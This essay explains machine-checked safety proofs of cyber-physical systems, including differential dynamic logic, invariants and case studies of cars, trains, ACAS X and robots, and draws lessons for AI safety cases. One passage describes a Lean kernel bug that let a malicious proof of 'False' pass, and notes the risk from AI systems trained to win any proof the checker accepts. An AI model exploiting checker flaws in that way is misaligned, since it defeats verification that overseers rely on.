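# What machine-checked safety proofs of cyber-physical systems teach about the burden of proof in AI safety cases

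## What is a machine-checked safety proof, and why would an AI safety case want one?

A machine-checked safety proof is a mathematical proof that a model of a machine never reaches a dangerous state, written in enough detail for a computer program to check every step. Over the past two decades, researchers have written such proofs for trains, aircraft, cars and robots. *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) lists applications including the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system ACAS X and the Federal Railroad Administration's model of train control. Some AI safety researchers now want similar proofs for AI systems. The older work shows how much work such proofs take and what they leave unproven.

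### Machines with a continuum of states

Trains, aircraft and robots are cyber-physical systems, machines whose software controls physical motion or processes. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, repeats an international standard's statement that the computational and physical parts together determine the system's behaviour. So nobody can judge a train's braking software without knowing how the train physically brakes.

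A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines discrete steps (the controller's decisions) with continuous change (the physics). In a model of a car, the software chooses to brake or accelerate at separate instants. Between those instants, position and speed follow differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity changes. Such models usually also leave some choices open. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of the car in front. Nobody knows exactly what it will do or when, so the model allows every option and the proof has to cover them all.

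Position and speed are real numbers, so even one car has uncountably many possible states, more than an infinite list could contain. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster et al., 2024) gives this as the reason verifying such systems is generally intractable without abstraction. Each test run follows only one path through these states, so even a million runs leave gaps between the paths. Engineers assume that untested situations will turn out like similar tested ones, which is often reasonable. But controllers contain many thresholds, such as "brake if the gap falls below this distance", and a tiny difference near a threshold can decide whether the car stops or crashes.

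A proof avoids the problem by reasoning about conditions instead of individual states. Mitsch and Platzer (2017), in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, use the example of a person on an upward escalator. She starts at height 2 or more, the escalator rises at a constant speed (possibly zero), and whenever her height is above 1 she may step down by 1. The goal is to prove that she never falls off the bottom, below height 0. The condition "her height is greater than 0" holds at the start. Rising preserves it, and so does stepping down, because she only steps down by 1 when her height is above 1. A condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step or motion is called an invariant, and this one proves that she never falls off. This short argument covers every allowed starting height, every allowed speed and every sequence of steps, however long.

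### What the prover does and why people trust it

An interactive theorem prover is a program in which a person or an AI builds a proof and the computer checks every step. The user states the claim and breaks it into smaller claims, mostly with tactics, which are reusable scripts that tell the prover how to carry out part of a proof. For the escalator, the user only has to supply the invariant, and the tactics complete the proof.

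A fully automatic checker takes the model and the safety property and returns a verdict without human help. The best-known kind is the model checker, which searches systematically through the states a model can reach. Where such a tool works, it is the better choice. But Bohrer and Platzer (2019) point out in *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* that safety for hybrid systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Mitsch and Platzer add that the problem is not even semidecidable, meaning that no algorithm can confirm every true safety claim, even with unlimited time. An automatic tool must therefore restrict the systems it accepts or sometimes fail to return a verdict. With an interactive prover, a person can supply the missing idea, which is most often an invariant.

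For the 2026 round of a friendly competition among hybrid-system provers, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran the prover KeYmaera X on eight case studies of trains, aircraft and robots. It proved all eight with scripts that people had prepared, the slowest in about half a minute, but only five without the scripts, with five minutes allowed for each.

Checking every step helps only if the checker is correct, and a modern prover, with its proof search and user interface, is a large program that will have bugs. The standard remedy goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a prover announced in 1975. As Paulson (2025) explains in *50 years of proof assistants*, LCF had a protected data type for theorems, and the only way to create a value of that type was to apply the logic's rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems. The code for those rules is the kernel, the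 small part of a prover that must be correct for its proofs to be trustworthy. A bug anywhere else can at worst make a proof attempt fail.

Platzer puts the core of KeYmaera X at under 2,000 lines, short enough for a patient reader to go through. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) explains that readers can rely on its KeYmaera X proofs without trusting the tactics that produced them. They also don't need to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof, which is a large part of the appeal for AI.

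The trusted base of a proof is everything unproved that must be right for the proved claim to hold. KeYmaera X reduces a safety claim to questions of real arithmetic and passes these to outside solvers, Mathematica or Z3. Platzer describes a way to check the solvers' answers instead of trusting them, but it works in practice only for problems of medium complexity. The trusted base therefore usually includes a solver much larger than the 2,000-line kernel.

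Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026), a general-purpose prover, fixed one that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows, past the kernel. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, passed the official kernel. The same proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. Independent checkers are still the obvious defence. Lean (2026) was already hosting several on a public site in June, on the reasoning that disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

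In a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. He is probably right about which errors matter for authors who are trying to prove true things. The Lean bug could not be reached in ordinary use, because the normal front end catches the bad input. Soundness bugs are more worrying when an AI system's training rewards it for any proof that the checker accepts, because such a system is closer to the malicious program than to those authors.

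### The provers in use

Researchers have applied several provers to hybrid systems:

- KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are specialist tools for differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. A typical safety formula in dL means that if one condition holds at the start, another holds after every possible run of the model.
- Isabelle/HOL is a general-purpose prover. HHL Prover runs inside it and handles models with several processes that run in parallel and communicate, while HHLPy, a newer web-based relative written in Python and JavaScript, so far covers only sequential ones. IsaVODEs, the framework of Huerta y Munive and colleagues, brings dL-style reasoning to Isabelle's own library of mathematics.
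- PVS is another general-purpose prover, for which NASA's Langley Research Center maintains a library of more than 38,000 proved lemmas. Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, built a version of dL inside it. Users can reason there about an unknown but finite number of vehicles at once.
- Coq, now called Rocq, is general-purpose as well. Researchers have used both it and Isabelle/HOL to check that dL is sound, meaning that every formula it proves is true.

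Specialist and general-purpose tools differ in what the user has to trust. The core of KeYmaera X includes the axioms of dL without proof. Slagel and colleagues instead proved the rules of dL as lemmas in PVS, so a user who trusts PVS need not trust dL separately. General-purpose provers also include more mathematics. Huerta y Munive and colleagues note that KeYmaera X needed an extension to handle functions like sine and cosine, which Isabelle, Coq and the HOL provers had supported for years.

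### Where a proof would fit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim is what the developer or operator wants others to accept, for example that trains on a certain line will not run past the point they have permission to reach. The evidence might include braking measurements, test logs, inspection records and perhaps a proof about the controller. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. A sceptical reader should attack this part, because sound evidence can still fail to support the claim.

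An AI safety case has the same structure, with an AI system in place of the train. Much of the available evidence is test results, which have the same weakness as test drives. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs to a general-purpose AI system, even though those inputs do not form a continuum. A proof is attractive because it would cover every case its model includes, but it would not cover cases the model leaves out.

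Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals centred on such a proof. Each needs a world model, which is a formal description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment, and a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model corresponds quite closely to the equation for the moving stairs in the escalator proof, and the specification to "never below height 0".

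The words "relative to" are important in that description. Platzer illustrates why with a file that contains a verified model of a bouncing ball. If you rename the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and run the prover again, the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer.

### The proof burden

The proof burden is all the work that people or their tools must do before a proof can support a safety decision. It has five parts: modelling, specifying, proving, checking the model against the world, and maintenance. Even Platzer's bouncing ball, which is about as simple as a hybrid system gets, shows four of these parts.

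Modelling means writing down how the system behaves. The ball falls under gravity, and when it hits the ground its velocity reverses, scaled by a damping coefficient *c* between 0 and 1. Even this model involves a judgement, because it treats the bounce as instantaneous, while a real ball squashes and recovers over a short time.

Specifying means stating what counts as safe and from which starting conditions. For example, a ball that starts at height *H* should stay between the ground and *H*. Platzer's first version of this seemingly obvious claim is false because it allows the ball to be thrown upwards at the start. The corrected version adds that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls downwards. It also sets *c* to 1 to keep the algebra short.

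Proving means finding an argument that the prover accepts. Here the argument relies on an invariant that links the height *x*, the velocity *v* and the strength of gravity *g*: 2*gx* = 2*gH* − *v*², together with *x* ≥ 0. The equation expresses conservation of energy. For a larger system, no familiar law of physics may supply the invariant, and finding it can take much of the effort.

Next comes checking the model against the world. With *c* equal to 1 the ball bounces back to its full height forever, and no real ball does that. Platzer derives from the model a runtime monitor, a check during operation that the system still behaves as its proved model says, and notes that any real ball would violate it. The proof is flawless and the model is wrong. (Real balls do stay below *H*, as it happens. The proof just isn't about them.)

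Maintenance is the work of keeping a proof valid when the machine, the specification or the prover changes. The ball needs none, but the competition results of Mitsch and colleagues include an example. On the same 141 problems about continuous motion, KeYmaera X proved 96 with human hints in 2025 and 56 in 2026. The number fell because the developers had changed the command-line interface so that the prover no longer fell back on full automation when a user's tactic failed. Full automation by itself improved over the same year, from 59 problems to 85.

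In law, "burden of proof" instead refers to which side has to establish a disputed point, and to what standard. In this sense, the burden for an AI system could fall on the developer to show that it is safe or on a regulator to show that it is dangerous. Where the burden falls determines who pays for the modelling, proving and checking, but not how much of that work a sound proof needs.

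## How is a safety proof of a moving machine built?

The usual teaching example is a car that must stop before an obstacle. The car is at position *x* on a straight road, moving at speed *v*, and the obstacle is at position *m*. The car can brake at rate *b* or accelerate at rate *A*, and its software chooses between the two at least once every *ε* seconds (the control cycle). The proof keeps these quantities as symbols, so it covers a loaded lorry as well as a sports car. The numerical examples below use a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), *A* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *ε* = 0.1 s.

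### Writing the model

In dL the model of a machine is a hybrid program, written in a small programming language that includes differential equations. Platzer builds all such programs from six constructs:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | sets *x* to the value of *e* instantly |
| `?Q` | continues if *Q* is true and discards the run otherwise |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | changes *x* at the rate *f*(*x*) for any length of time, as long as *Q* stays true |
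| `α ∪ β` | runs either *α* or *β* |
| `α; β` | runs *α*, then *β* |
| `α*` | repeats *α* any number of times, including zero |

The prime in *x*′ stands for the rate of change of *x*. Platzer, in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, models the car essentially as follows, where `safe` stands for a condition that someone still has to work out:

```
software  =  (a := −b) ∪ (?safe; a := A)
physics   =  t := 0; {t' = 1, x' = v, v' = a & t ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0}
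car       =  (software; physics)*
```

The software may always brake, but it may accelerate only if `safe` is true. The physics begins by resetting a clock. Position then changes at rate *v* and speed at rate *a* until the clock reaches *ε* at the latest. The condition *v* ≥ 0 reflects the fact that a braking car stops rather than reverses. The star repeats the whole cycle.

The program specifies when the car is allowed to accelerate but doesn't require it to, so a proof about the program covers both a timid driver and one who accelerates at every opportunity.

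A person supplied all of this and could have chosen differently. In an alternative model, the physics pauses at the exact moment the car reaches its last safe braking point. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) point out in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* that this version is easier to prove safe but hard or impossible to build, because it needs a sensor that measures position and speed continuously.

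They also warn against writing the safety requirement into the physics. Suppose a cruise control must never exceed a set speed, and the modeller writes "speed ≤ set speed" after the `&`. The safety proof then succeeds even for a controller that always accelerates, because the model's physics doesn't allow the car to go too fast. Only conditions that nature or the hardware enforces belong after the `&`. For the braking car, *v* ≥ 0 is reasonable, while *t* ≤ *ε* is a commitment that the controller's engineers have to keep.

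### Stating the claim

dL adds two operators to ordinary logic. The formula [*α*]*P* means that *P* is true after every run of the program *α*, and ⟨*α*⟩*P* means that *P* is true after at least one run. "After every run" sounds weaker than "always", but here the two coincide. The differential equation can stop at any instant and the loop can end after any round, so every moment of the drive is the end of some run.

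For the program `car`, the safety claim is:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ ε > 0  →  [car] x ≤ m
```

Read aloud, it goes roughly like this: "Suppose the car is not rolling backwards, its brakes work, and it is slow enough to stop in the distance it has left. Then whatever it chooses at each cycle, and however long it drives, it never passes *m*." (It may come to rest exactly at *m*.)

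The condition *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) means that the car is slow enough to stop in time. A car that brakes at rate *b* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops, and the condition requires this distance to be at most *m* − *x*. Platzer gives a dL formula showing that the condition holds if and only if braking immediately would keep the car before *m*. No weaker starting condition would work, since a car that violates this one hits the obstacle whatever its software does.

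A car that never moves also satisfies the safety claim. Platzer therefore states a separate claim, using ⟨ ⟩, that the car can get past any given point if the stopping point *m* is chosen suitably.

### Working out when the car may accelerate

The designer has to find the condition `safe`, the guard that must hold before the car may accelerate. Once the car starts to accelerate, the software might not be able to act again for *ε* seconds. So accelerating is safe only if the car could accelerate for the full *ε* seconds, then brake, and still stop in time. Quesel and colleagues use school mechanics to turn this requirement into a formula.

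During the *ε* seconds the car covers *εv* + *Aε*²/2 and reaches speed *v* + *Aε*. Braking from that speed takes (*v* + *Aε*)²/(2*b*), which multiplies out to *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b*)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*). Adding the two distances gives the guard:

```
m − x  ≥  v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)
```

For the figures above, the first term is 400/10 = 40 m. The second is 1.4 × (0.01 + 2) = 2.814 m, so the car may accelerate only if it is at least about 42.8 m from the obstacle. The car travels 2.01 m of the extra 2.8 m during the control cycle, and the other 0.8 m is the added distance it needs to brake from 20.2 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

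Suppose a programmer forgot the delay and allowed the car to accelerate 40 m from the obstacle. A tenth of a second later the car would be 37.99 m away at 20.2 m/s, and even with full braking it would hit the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s. A fixed buffer of 3 m would prevent the collision at this speed but not at 40 m/s, where the extra distance needed is 5.6 m. Quesel and colleagues warn against using a fixed buffer, because no constant margin is large enough for every car and speed.

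The prover can also help with the design. Quesel and colleagues tried to prove that a single cycle was safe for a car that could accelerate at will. The attempt inevitably failed, but one of the formulas left over was the braking condition, slightly rearranged. KeYmaera also produced a counterexample in which a car 23 units before the stop sign was travelling at a speed of 986. The model's assumptions did not rule out this speed, although no real car travels that fast.

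But a prover won't catch every mistake in a guard. Platzer's survey prints this guard with *x* − *m* where it should have *m* − *x*. Since *x* − *m* is negative before the car reaches the obstacle, a car with the printed guard could never speed up. The safety claim would still be true, and a prover could still prove it.

### The invariant and its three obligations

The loop in `car` can repeat any number of times, so a proof can't go through the rounds one by one. It needs an invariant, and here the person's insight is that the car should always be able to stop in time:

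```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  ∧  v ≥ 0
```

In KeYmaera X, the user can write the invariant into the model file, next to the loop. The prover must then prove that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies safety, and that every cycle preserves it.

The invariant holds at the start because the claim assumes both of its parts. It also implies safety. A square is never negative, so 2*b*(*m* − *x*) is not negative, and since *b* is positive, *x* ≤ *m*.

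Preservation takes more work. The prover breaks the cycle into pieces with the axioms of dL, most of which are equivalences that exchange a program for smaller ones:

- Choice: [*α* ∪ *β*]*P* is equivalent to [*α*]*P* ∧ [*β*]*P*. Either branch might run, so both must be safe.
- Sequence: [*α*; *β*]*P* is equivalent to [*α*][*β*]*P*.
- Test: [?*Q*]*P* is equivalent to *Q* → *P*. In the accelerating branch, this turns the guard into an assumption that the proof can use.
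- Assignment: to show that *P* holds after *x* := *e*, put *e* in place of *x* in *P*.

These steps are routine, and the prover does them automatically. Two questions about continuous motion remain, one for braking and one for accelerating.

For braking, we can write the invariant as *r* ≥ 0, where *r* = 2*b*(*m* − *x*) − *v*². Dividing *r* by 2*b* gives the car's reserve in metres, which is the distance it would have to spare if it braked now. Differentiating *r* gives *r*′ = −2*bx*′ − 2*vv*′. While the car brakes, *x*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −*b*, so *r*′ = −2*bv* + 2*bv* = 0. The reserve stays constant because each metre the car travels while braking reduces both its distance to *m* and its remaining braking distance by a metre.

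While the car accelerates, *v*′ = *A* and the same calculation gives *r*′ = −2*v*(*A* + *b*). The reserve shrinks whenever the car is moving, so here the proof needs the guard. After *t* seconds the car has speed *v* + *At* and position *x* + *vt* + *At*²/2. Substituting these into the invariant and rearranging gives:

```
2b(m − x)  ≥  v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt)
```

This inequality has to hold for every *t* from 0 to *ε*. At *t* = *ε* it is the guard multiplied by 2*b*. The right-hand side grows with *t*, so the inequality also holds at every earlier moment. The other half of the invariant, *v* ≥ 0, follows from the condition after the `&`.

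Quesel and colleagues used KeYmaera to verify a version of this car that could also stay put when stopped. The proof took 107 steps, none of them interactive, and ran in 0.7 seconds. Their summary lists finding the safe control condition as the design work for this example.

### Reasoning about motion without solving it

The argument for braking used a differential invariant, a condition that you can prove stays true by looking only at rates of change. In its simplest form, the rule lets you conclude that *e* ≥ 0 throughout a motion if *e* ≥ 0 at the start and the derivative of *e* is at least 0 wherever the motion is allowed to go. You get the derivative by differentiating *e* symbolically and replacing *x*′ and *v*′ with the right-hand sides of the differential equations, so you don't need to know where the car will be at time *t*.

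For a car on a straight road this is only a convenience, because the solution is a simple polynomial. But Platzer notes that most differential equations have no closed-form solution, and that those solutions that do exist quickly lead to undecidable arithmetic. Steering is enough to cause this second problem, because the solution then contains sines and cosines.

Quesel and colleagues avoid sines and cosines by describing the car's heading with two numbers, *p* and *q*, instead of an angle. If the car turns at rate *ω*, then *p*′ = −*ωq* and *q*′ = *ωp*. The heading must always have length 1, so the proof needs *p*² + *q*² to stay equal to 1. The derivative of this sum is −2*ωpq* + 2*ωpq* = 0, so the sum stays constant. The proof that this car stays in its lane was much less automatic than the one for the straight road, with 170 of its 737 steps done interactively.

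Sometimes a proof that uses derivatives needs another fact first. Suppose you want to show, without solving the differential equations, that an accelerating car's position is *x*₀ + *v*₀*t* + *At*²/2, where *x*₀ and *v*₀ are its position and speed at the start of the cycle. The position changes at rate *v*, and the formula changes at rate *v*₀ + *At*. These rates are equal only if *v* = *v*₀ + *At*, so you prove that first, which is easy because both sides change at rate *A*, and add it to the conditions after the `&`. This step, called a differential cut, is sound because the motion already obeys the added condition.

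A differential cut works like a lemma, an intermediate result that a proof establishes first and then uses. Gentzen showed in the 1930s that in ordinary first-order logic, any theorem provable with lemmas is also provable without them. But according to Platzer's *Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), some true properties of differential equations can be proved only with differential cuts. For those proofs, a person or a search procedure has to find the intermediate fact.

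### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

Once the axioms have removed all the programs, a statement about real numbers remains, such as the claim that the inequality above holds for every *t* from 0 to *ε*. Quantifier elimination is an algorithm that turns a statement containing "for every" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without those phrases. For example, when *a* ≠ 0, "there exists a real *x* with *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" is equivalent to *b*² − 4*ac* ≥ 0.

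The algorithm can derive the main part of the car's invariant, which the designer would otherwise have to work out. "For every *t* ≥ 0, *x* + *vt* − *bt*²/2 ≤ *m*" means that a braking car never passes *m*. If the car starts before *m* and isn't moving backwards, eliminating *t* yields *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*).

Tarski proved that quantifier elimination always succeeds for statements built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. This part of the problem is therefore decidable, but it can take an enormous amount of computation. Davenport and Heintz showed that the worst-case complexity is doubly exponential, as Quesel and colleagues recount. Mitsch and Platzer add that practical implementations are doubly exponential in the number of variables. For example, the doubly exponential function 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for *n* = 3 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

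The solver handles the car's inequality easily even though it has seven variables, so the worst case is not the usual one. On larger models, however, the solver may run for hours without an answer, and a person then has to make the problem easier. They can discard assumptions that the current step doesn't need, or supply a hint. For the car, the hint would be that the right-hand side grows with *t*, so checking *t* = *ε* is enough, which eliminates one variable.

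Changing the model may be the most effective way to make a tough proof easier. Quesel and colleagues consider a realistic formula for braking, with torque, friction and air resistance, which would add five variables. They instead let the braking rate take any value between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, which adds only one. The simpler model is also more general, because it covers any brakes that stay within that range. However, the car must be controlled as if its brakes were the weakest in the range, even when they are better.

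### Why automation cannot do everything

Unlike real arithmetic, the safety of hybrid systems is undecidable, and the loop alone is enough to make it so. A hybrid program with assignments, tests and repetition on numbers of unlimited size can simulate any computer program. An algorithm that decided safety for all hybrid programs could therefore also decide whether any given computer program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

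A prover can unroll the loop and check one round, then two, then three. This is a good way to find bugs, but if the system is safe, the checking never ends. And as Platzer notes, no algorithm is certain to detect every unsafe hybrid system eventually, even within very simple classes.

Full automation is possible for narrower classes of systems. If every continuous variable is a clock that runs at rate 1 and can only be reset to zero, tools such as Uppaal can determine whether the system ever reaches a bad state. If variables may change at other rates, even within constant bounds, the question is undecidable.

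Outside those classes, a person often has to supply the invariant. Aréchiga, Kapinski and colleagues (2015), in *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety*, note that the usual proof rule requires a single invariant for the whole system, while the designer of an engine controller typically understands one operating mode at a time. They added a rule to KeYmaera that lets a proof use this partial knowledge. If you can show that a region is safe and that the system never leaves it after entering, the rest of the proof only has to deal with behaviour outside the region. With this rule they proved that a simplified engine controller keeps the ratio of air to fuel within 10% of its target.

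Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no set of rules can by itself prove every valid dL formula, meaning every formula that is true in all states. But Platzer's relative completeness theorem shows that every valid dL formula can be proved from valid formulas about differential equations. He also proved a counterpart that starts from purely discrete systems. dL therefore has all the rules it needs for choices, sequences and loops. If a true claim hasn't been proved, either nobody has found the right steps or the difficulty lies in the differential equations.

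Platzer reports that, for polynomial differential equations, dL can prove or disprove that a candidate written in real arithmetic is an invariant. An engineer who proposes a wrong candidate can therefore get a proof that it is wrong, if the arithmetic finishes in time.

Even with these theorems, proving safety is not automatic. The relative completeness theorem constructively reduces questions about hybrid systems to questions about differential equations. No algorithm can answer all of these questions about differential equations, because it would then also decide the safety of hybrid systems, which is impossible. The result about invariants covers checking a candidate, not finding a good one. Neither theorem puts a practical limit on the length of a proof or the time needed to find it, so a competent team could run out of time before proving a true safety claim about a large aircraft model,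 even though the claim is provable in Platzer's sense.

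## How much human work do these proofs take?

KeYmaera took 0.7 seconds to prove the braking car safe, but that excludes the time people spent on the model, the guard and the invariant. Researchers usually report how long the computer ran and how many steps the proof has, but rarely how many hours they worked on it.

### Results from the prover competition

For the 2026 prover competition, Mitsch and colleagues ran KeYmaera X on the same problems with a script written for each one and also automatically, given only the model and the safety claim. A third mode, with hints such as invariants, lies between the two. The 2025 results come from Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

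| Problems | Total | Scripted, 2026 | Automatic, 2026 | Automatic, 2025 | Slowest scripted proof, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small designs | 61 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 4.7 s |
| Nonlinear models | 141 | 101 | 85 | 59 | 14.2 s |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 31.2 s |

The small designs are short models that combine choices, loops and motion in different ways. The nonlinear models are differential equations without any software. Their variables multiply each other, as in *x*′ = 2*x* − 2*xy*. The case studies are simplified versions of published work on trains, aircraft and robots.

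On the nonlinear models, automation is quickly catching up with scripts. Scripts produced 48 more proofs than automation in 2025 but only 16 more in 2026, partly because the number of scripted proofs fell from 107 to 101. Similarly, Mitsch, Sogokon and colleagues (2019) found in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* that a new version of KeYmaera X could prove about as much automatically as the previous version had proved from scripts.

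Even with scripts, KeYmaera X left 40 of the 141 nonlinear models unproved. HHLPy, whose users supply the invariants and choose a proof rule for each, proved 103. For most of the rest, its developers had not found a suitable invariant, and a faster computer would not help much with those.

The times in the table measure how long the computer took to run a finished script. They exclude the hours spent writing the script, including failed attempts. A short running time can even be a sign of extra human work. In one 2019 problem, four aircraft avoid each other by flying in a circle, and the safety claim covers all six pairs. The competitors changed the script so that KeYmaera X proved the parts of this claim separately, and the running time fell from 1,306 seconds to 148.

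The five-of-eight result doesn't imply that an engineer's new model has a 60% chance of an automatic proof, because the case studies have not changed since 2019 and the developers have had years to improve the prover on them. The case studies also leave out some of the hardest parts of the original work. Two of the three train problems are claims that the older KeYmaera proved without human interaction in 2009.

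### The European Train Control System

Those claims come from Platzer and Quesel's *European Train Control System*, a study of the European standard for keeping trains apart. At the standard's most advanced level, a radio controller by the track gives each train a movement authority, permission to travel up to a certain point. The controller extends the authority as the track ahead becomes free. If the authorities never overlap and every train stays within its own, no two trains can collide. The proof therefore only has to cover one train and its radio controller, however many trains are on the line.

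In the model, an authority consists of a point *e*, a speed limit *d* that applies beyond *e*, and a recommended speed. If *d* is zero, the train has to stop by *e*. The safety claim is that a train past *e* never travels faster than *d*.

Platzer and Quesel first wrote a model that followed the official specification, and it was unsafe. The radio controller could send any authority it liked, including one that required a fast train to stop on the spot. The model also left open how far before *e* the train should start braking. They then worked out the missing conditions one at a time. For a train at position *p* with speed *v* and braking rate *b*, the first condition is:

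```
v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − p)
```

This is the braking car's invariant, except that the train only has to slow down to *d*. The second condition limits what the radio controller may send. If the old authority had the values *e*₀ and *d*₀, the new one must satisfy:

```
d₀² − d² ≤ 2b(e − e₀)
```

For example, suppose trains brake at 0.5 m/s² and the old authority lets them pass *e*₀ at 40 m/s. A new authority that requires them to stop must then end at least 1,600 m beyond *e*₀. The radio controller doesn't need to know the train's position or speed, which is useful because radio messages can arrive late or get lost. The third condition gives the distance at which the train must start braking, and it is the same formula as the car's guard when *d* = 0.

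The main error the study found was that the official specification contained none of these conditions, although safety depends on them. Real trains may still have been safe, because whoever installs the system has to choose these values and may choose them well.

Platzer and Quesel list twelve machine-checked results, which took 1,385 proof steps and about 37 minutes of computer time in total. Only 54 of the steps were human interactions. Half of the results, including the main safety theorem, needed no interaction. Two results about a more realistic speed controller, which reacts to both the current speed error and the errors accumulated over time, took 35 of the 54 interactions. The controller's equations have no simple solution, so those proofs had to use differential invariants.

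The number of variables in a theorem is a poor guide to this effort. The main safety theorem has 14 variables and its proof needed no human interaction, while the safety theorem for the realistic controller has 15 and its proof needed 16 interactions.

At ten minutes each, the 54 interactions would have taken about nine hours. The study surely took much longer, since Platzer and Quesel published a short report on it in 2008 and the full version in 2009. Much of the time probably went into finding the three conditions and deciding what to prove, which the count of interactions doesn't include.

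### Two other train studies

A spot test revealed an error in the specification of China's train control system before any proof did. Mitsch, Sogokon and colleagues report that a train stopped unexpectedly where it had to change both its control level and its driving mode. The new mode starts with a speed limit of zero, which rises only after the driver confirms the change. The specification did not require the system to ask the driver for confirmation on that stretch of track, so the limit stayed at zero.

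Researchers later reproduced the failure in simulation and used HHL Prover to prove that, under the faulty specification, the train must stop there. The proof runs in 59 seconds, but people had to supply some of the invariants. A proof of safety alone would not have revealed the error, because a stationary train is safe.

Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) worked with the train model of the US Federal Railroad Administration, which also includes the forces that slopes and curves exert on a train. Platzer and Quesel could calculate a stopping distance from a single braking rate, but these forces make the rate change along the track. Gravity, for example, works against the brakes on a downhill stretch. The controller's estimate of the stopping distance must never be too short, but if it is much too long, trains will stop far from where they should.

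Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a project page on verified train control, provides a KeYmaera X file for this work. Other people can rerun the proof to check the result, but they can't learn from that how long the proof took to find.

### The ACAS X collision avoidance system

ACAS X advises an airline pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions and speeds for which a given piece of advice is safe, and proved the result with a hybrid-system prover. Safe here means that there is no near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

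Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, closing at 1,500 feet per second, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. To be safe, the aircraft must be 100 feet apart vertically by the time they are about 500 feet apart horizontally. If the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, it reaches the advised climb rate after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and needs 2.4 more seconds to gain the remaining 61. In those 10.6 seconds the aircraft come about 15,800 feet closer, so the advice is safe only if ACAS X gives it when they are at least about 16,300 feet (5 km) apart. The proof covers this kind of calculation for a range of distances, speeds and climb rates.

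Instead of doing this calculation during a flight, ACAS X looks up its advice in a very large table that an optimisation program filled in beforehand. Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advice with their proved safe regions. They did not prove the table correct, but they found cases in which their theorem did not support the advice. These cases give the developers specific situations to investigate, though they would not necessarily end in a collision, because the theorem rests on assumptions about how both aircraft fly.

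Seven people from two institutions wrote the first papers, and seven wrote the journal version, one of them new. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues name difficulties ranging from the size of the system to communication with engineers, but they consider it more important that industrial systems are rarely designed with verification in mind. For the train study, Platzer and Quesel could write a controller that suited their proof, whereas Jeannin and colleagues had to work with a design that other people had made for other reasons and were still changing. They collaborated closely with its developers and updated their evaluation to the newest version, run 13.

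### Ground robots

A robot that shares a room with people can't prevent every collision, since someone may walk into it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore had to decide which collisions are the robot's fault. They proved four versions of safety:

- Static safety: the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
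- Passive safety: the robot is never moving when a collision happens.
- Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop.
- Passive orientation safety: the robot is responsible only for the directions that its sensors cover.

The robot steers along curves, and further versions of the model allow for errors in its measured position and speed and for brakes that work only partly. For passive safety, the robot may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than:

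```
v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))
```

This is the car's guard plus the distance that an obstacle with a top speed of *V* can cover before the robot stops. The added distance can slow the robot down a lot. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds can pass through a door with 0.25 m to spare at 0.61 m/s when the obstacles are stationary, but only at 0.12 m/s when they may move at 1 m/s.

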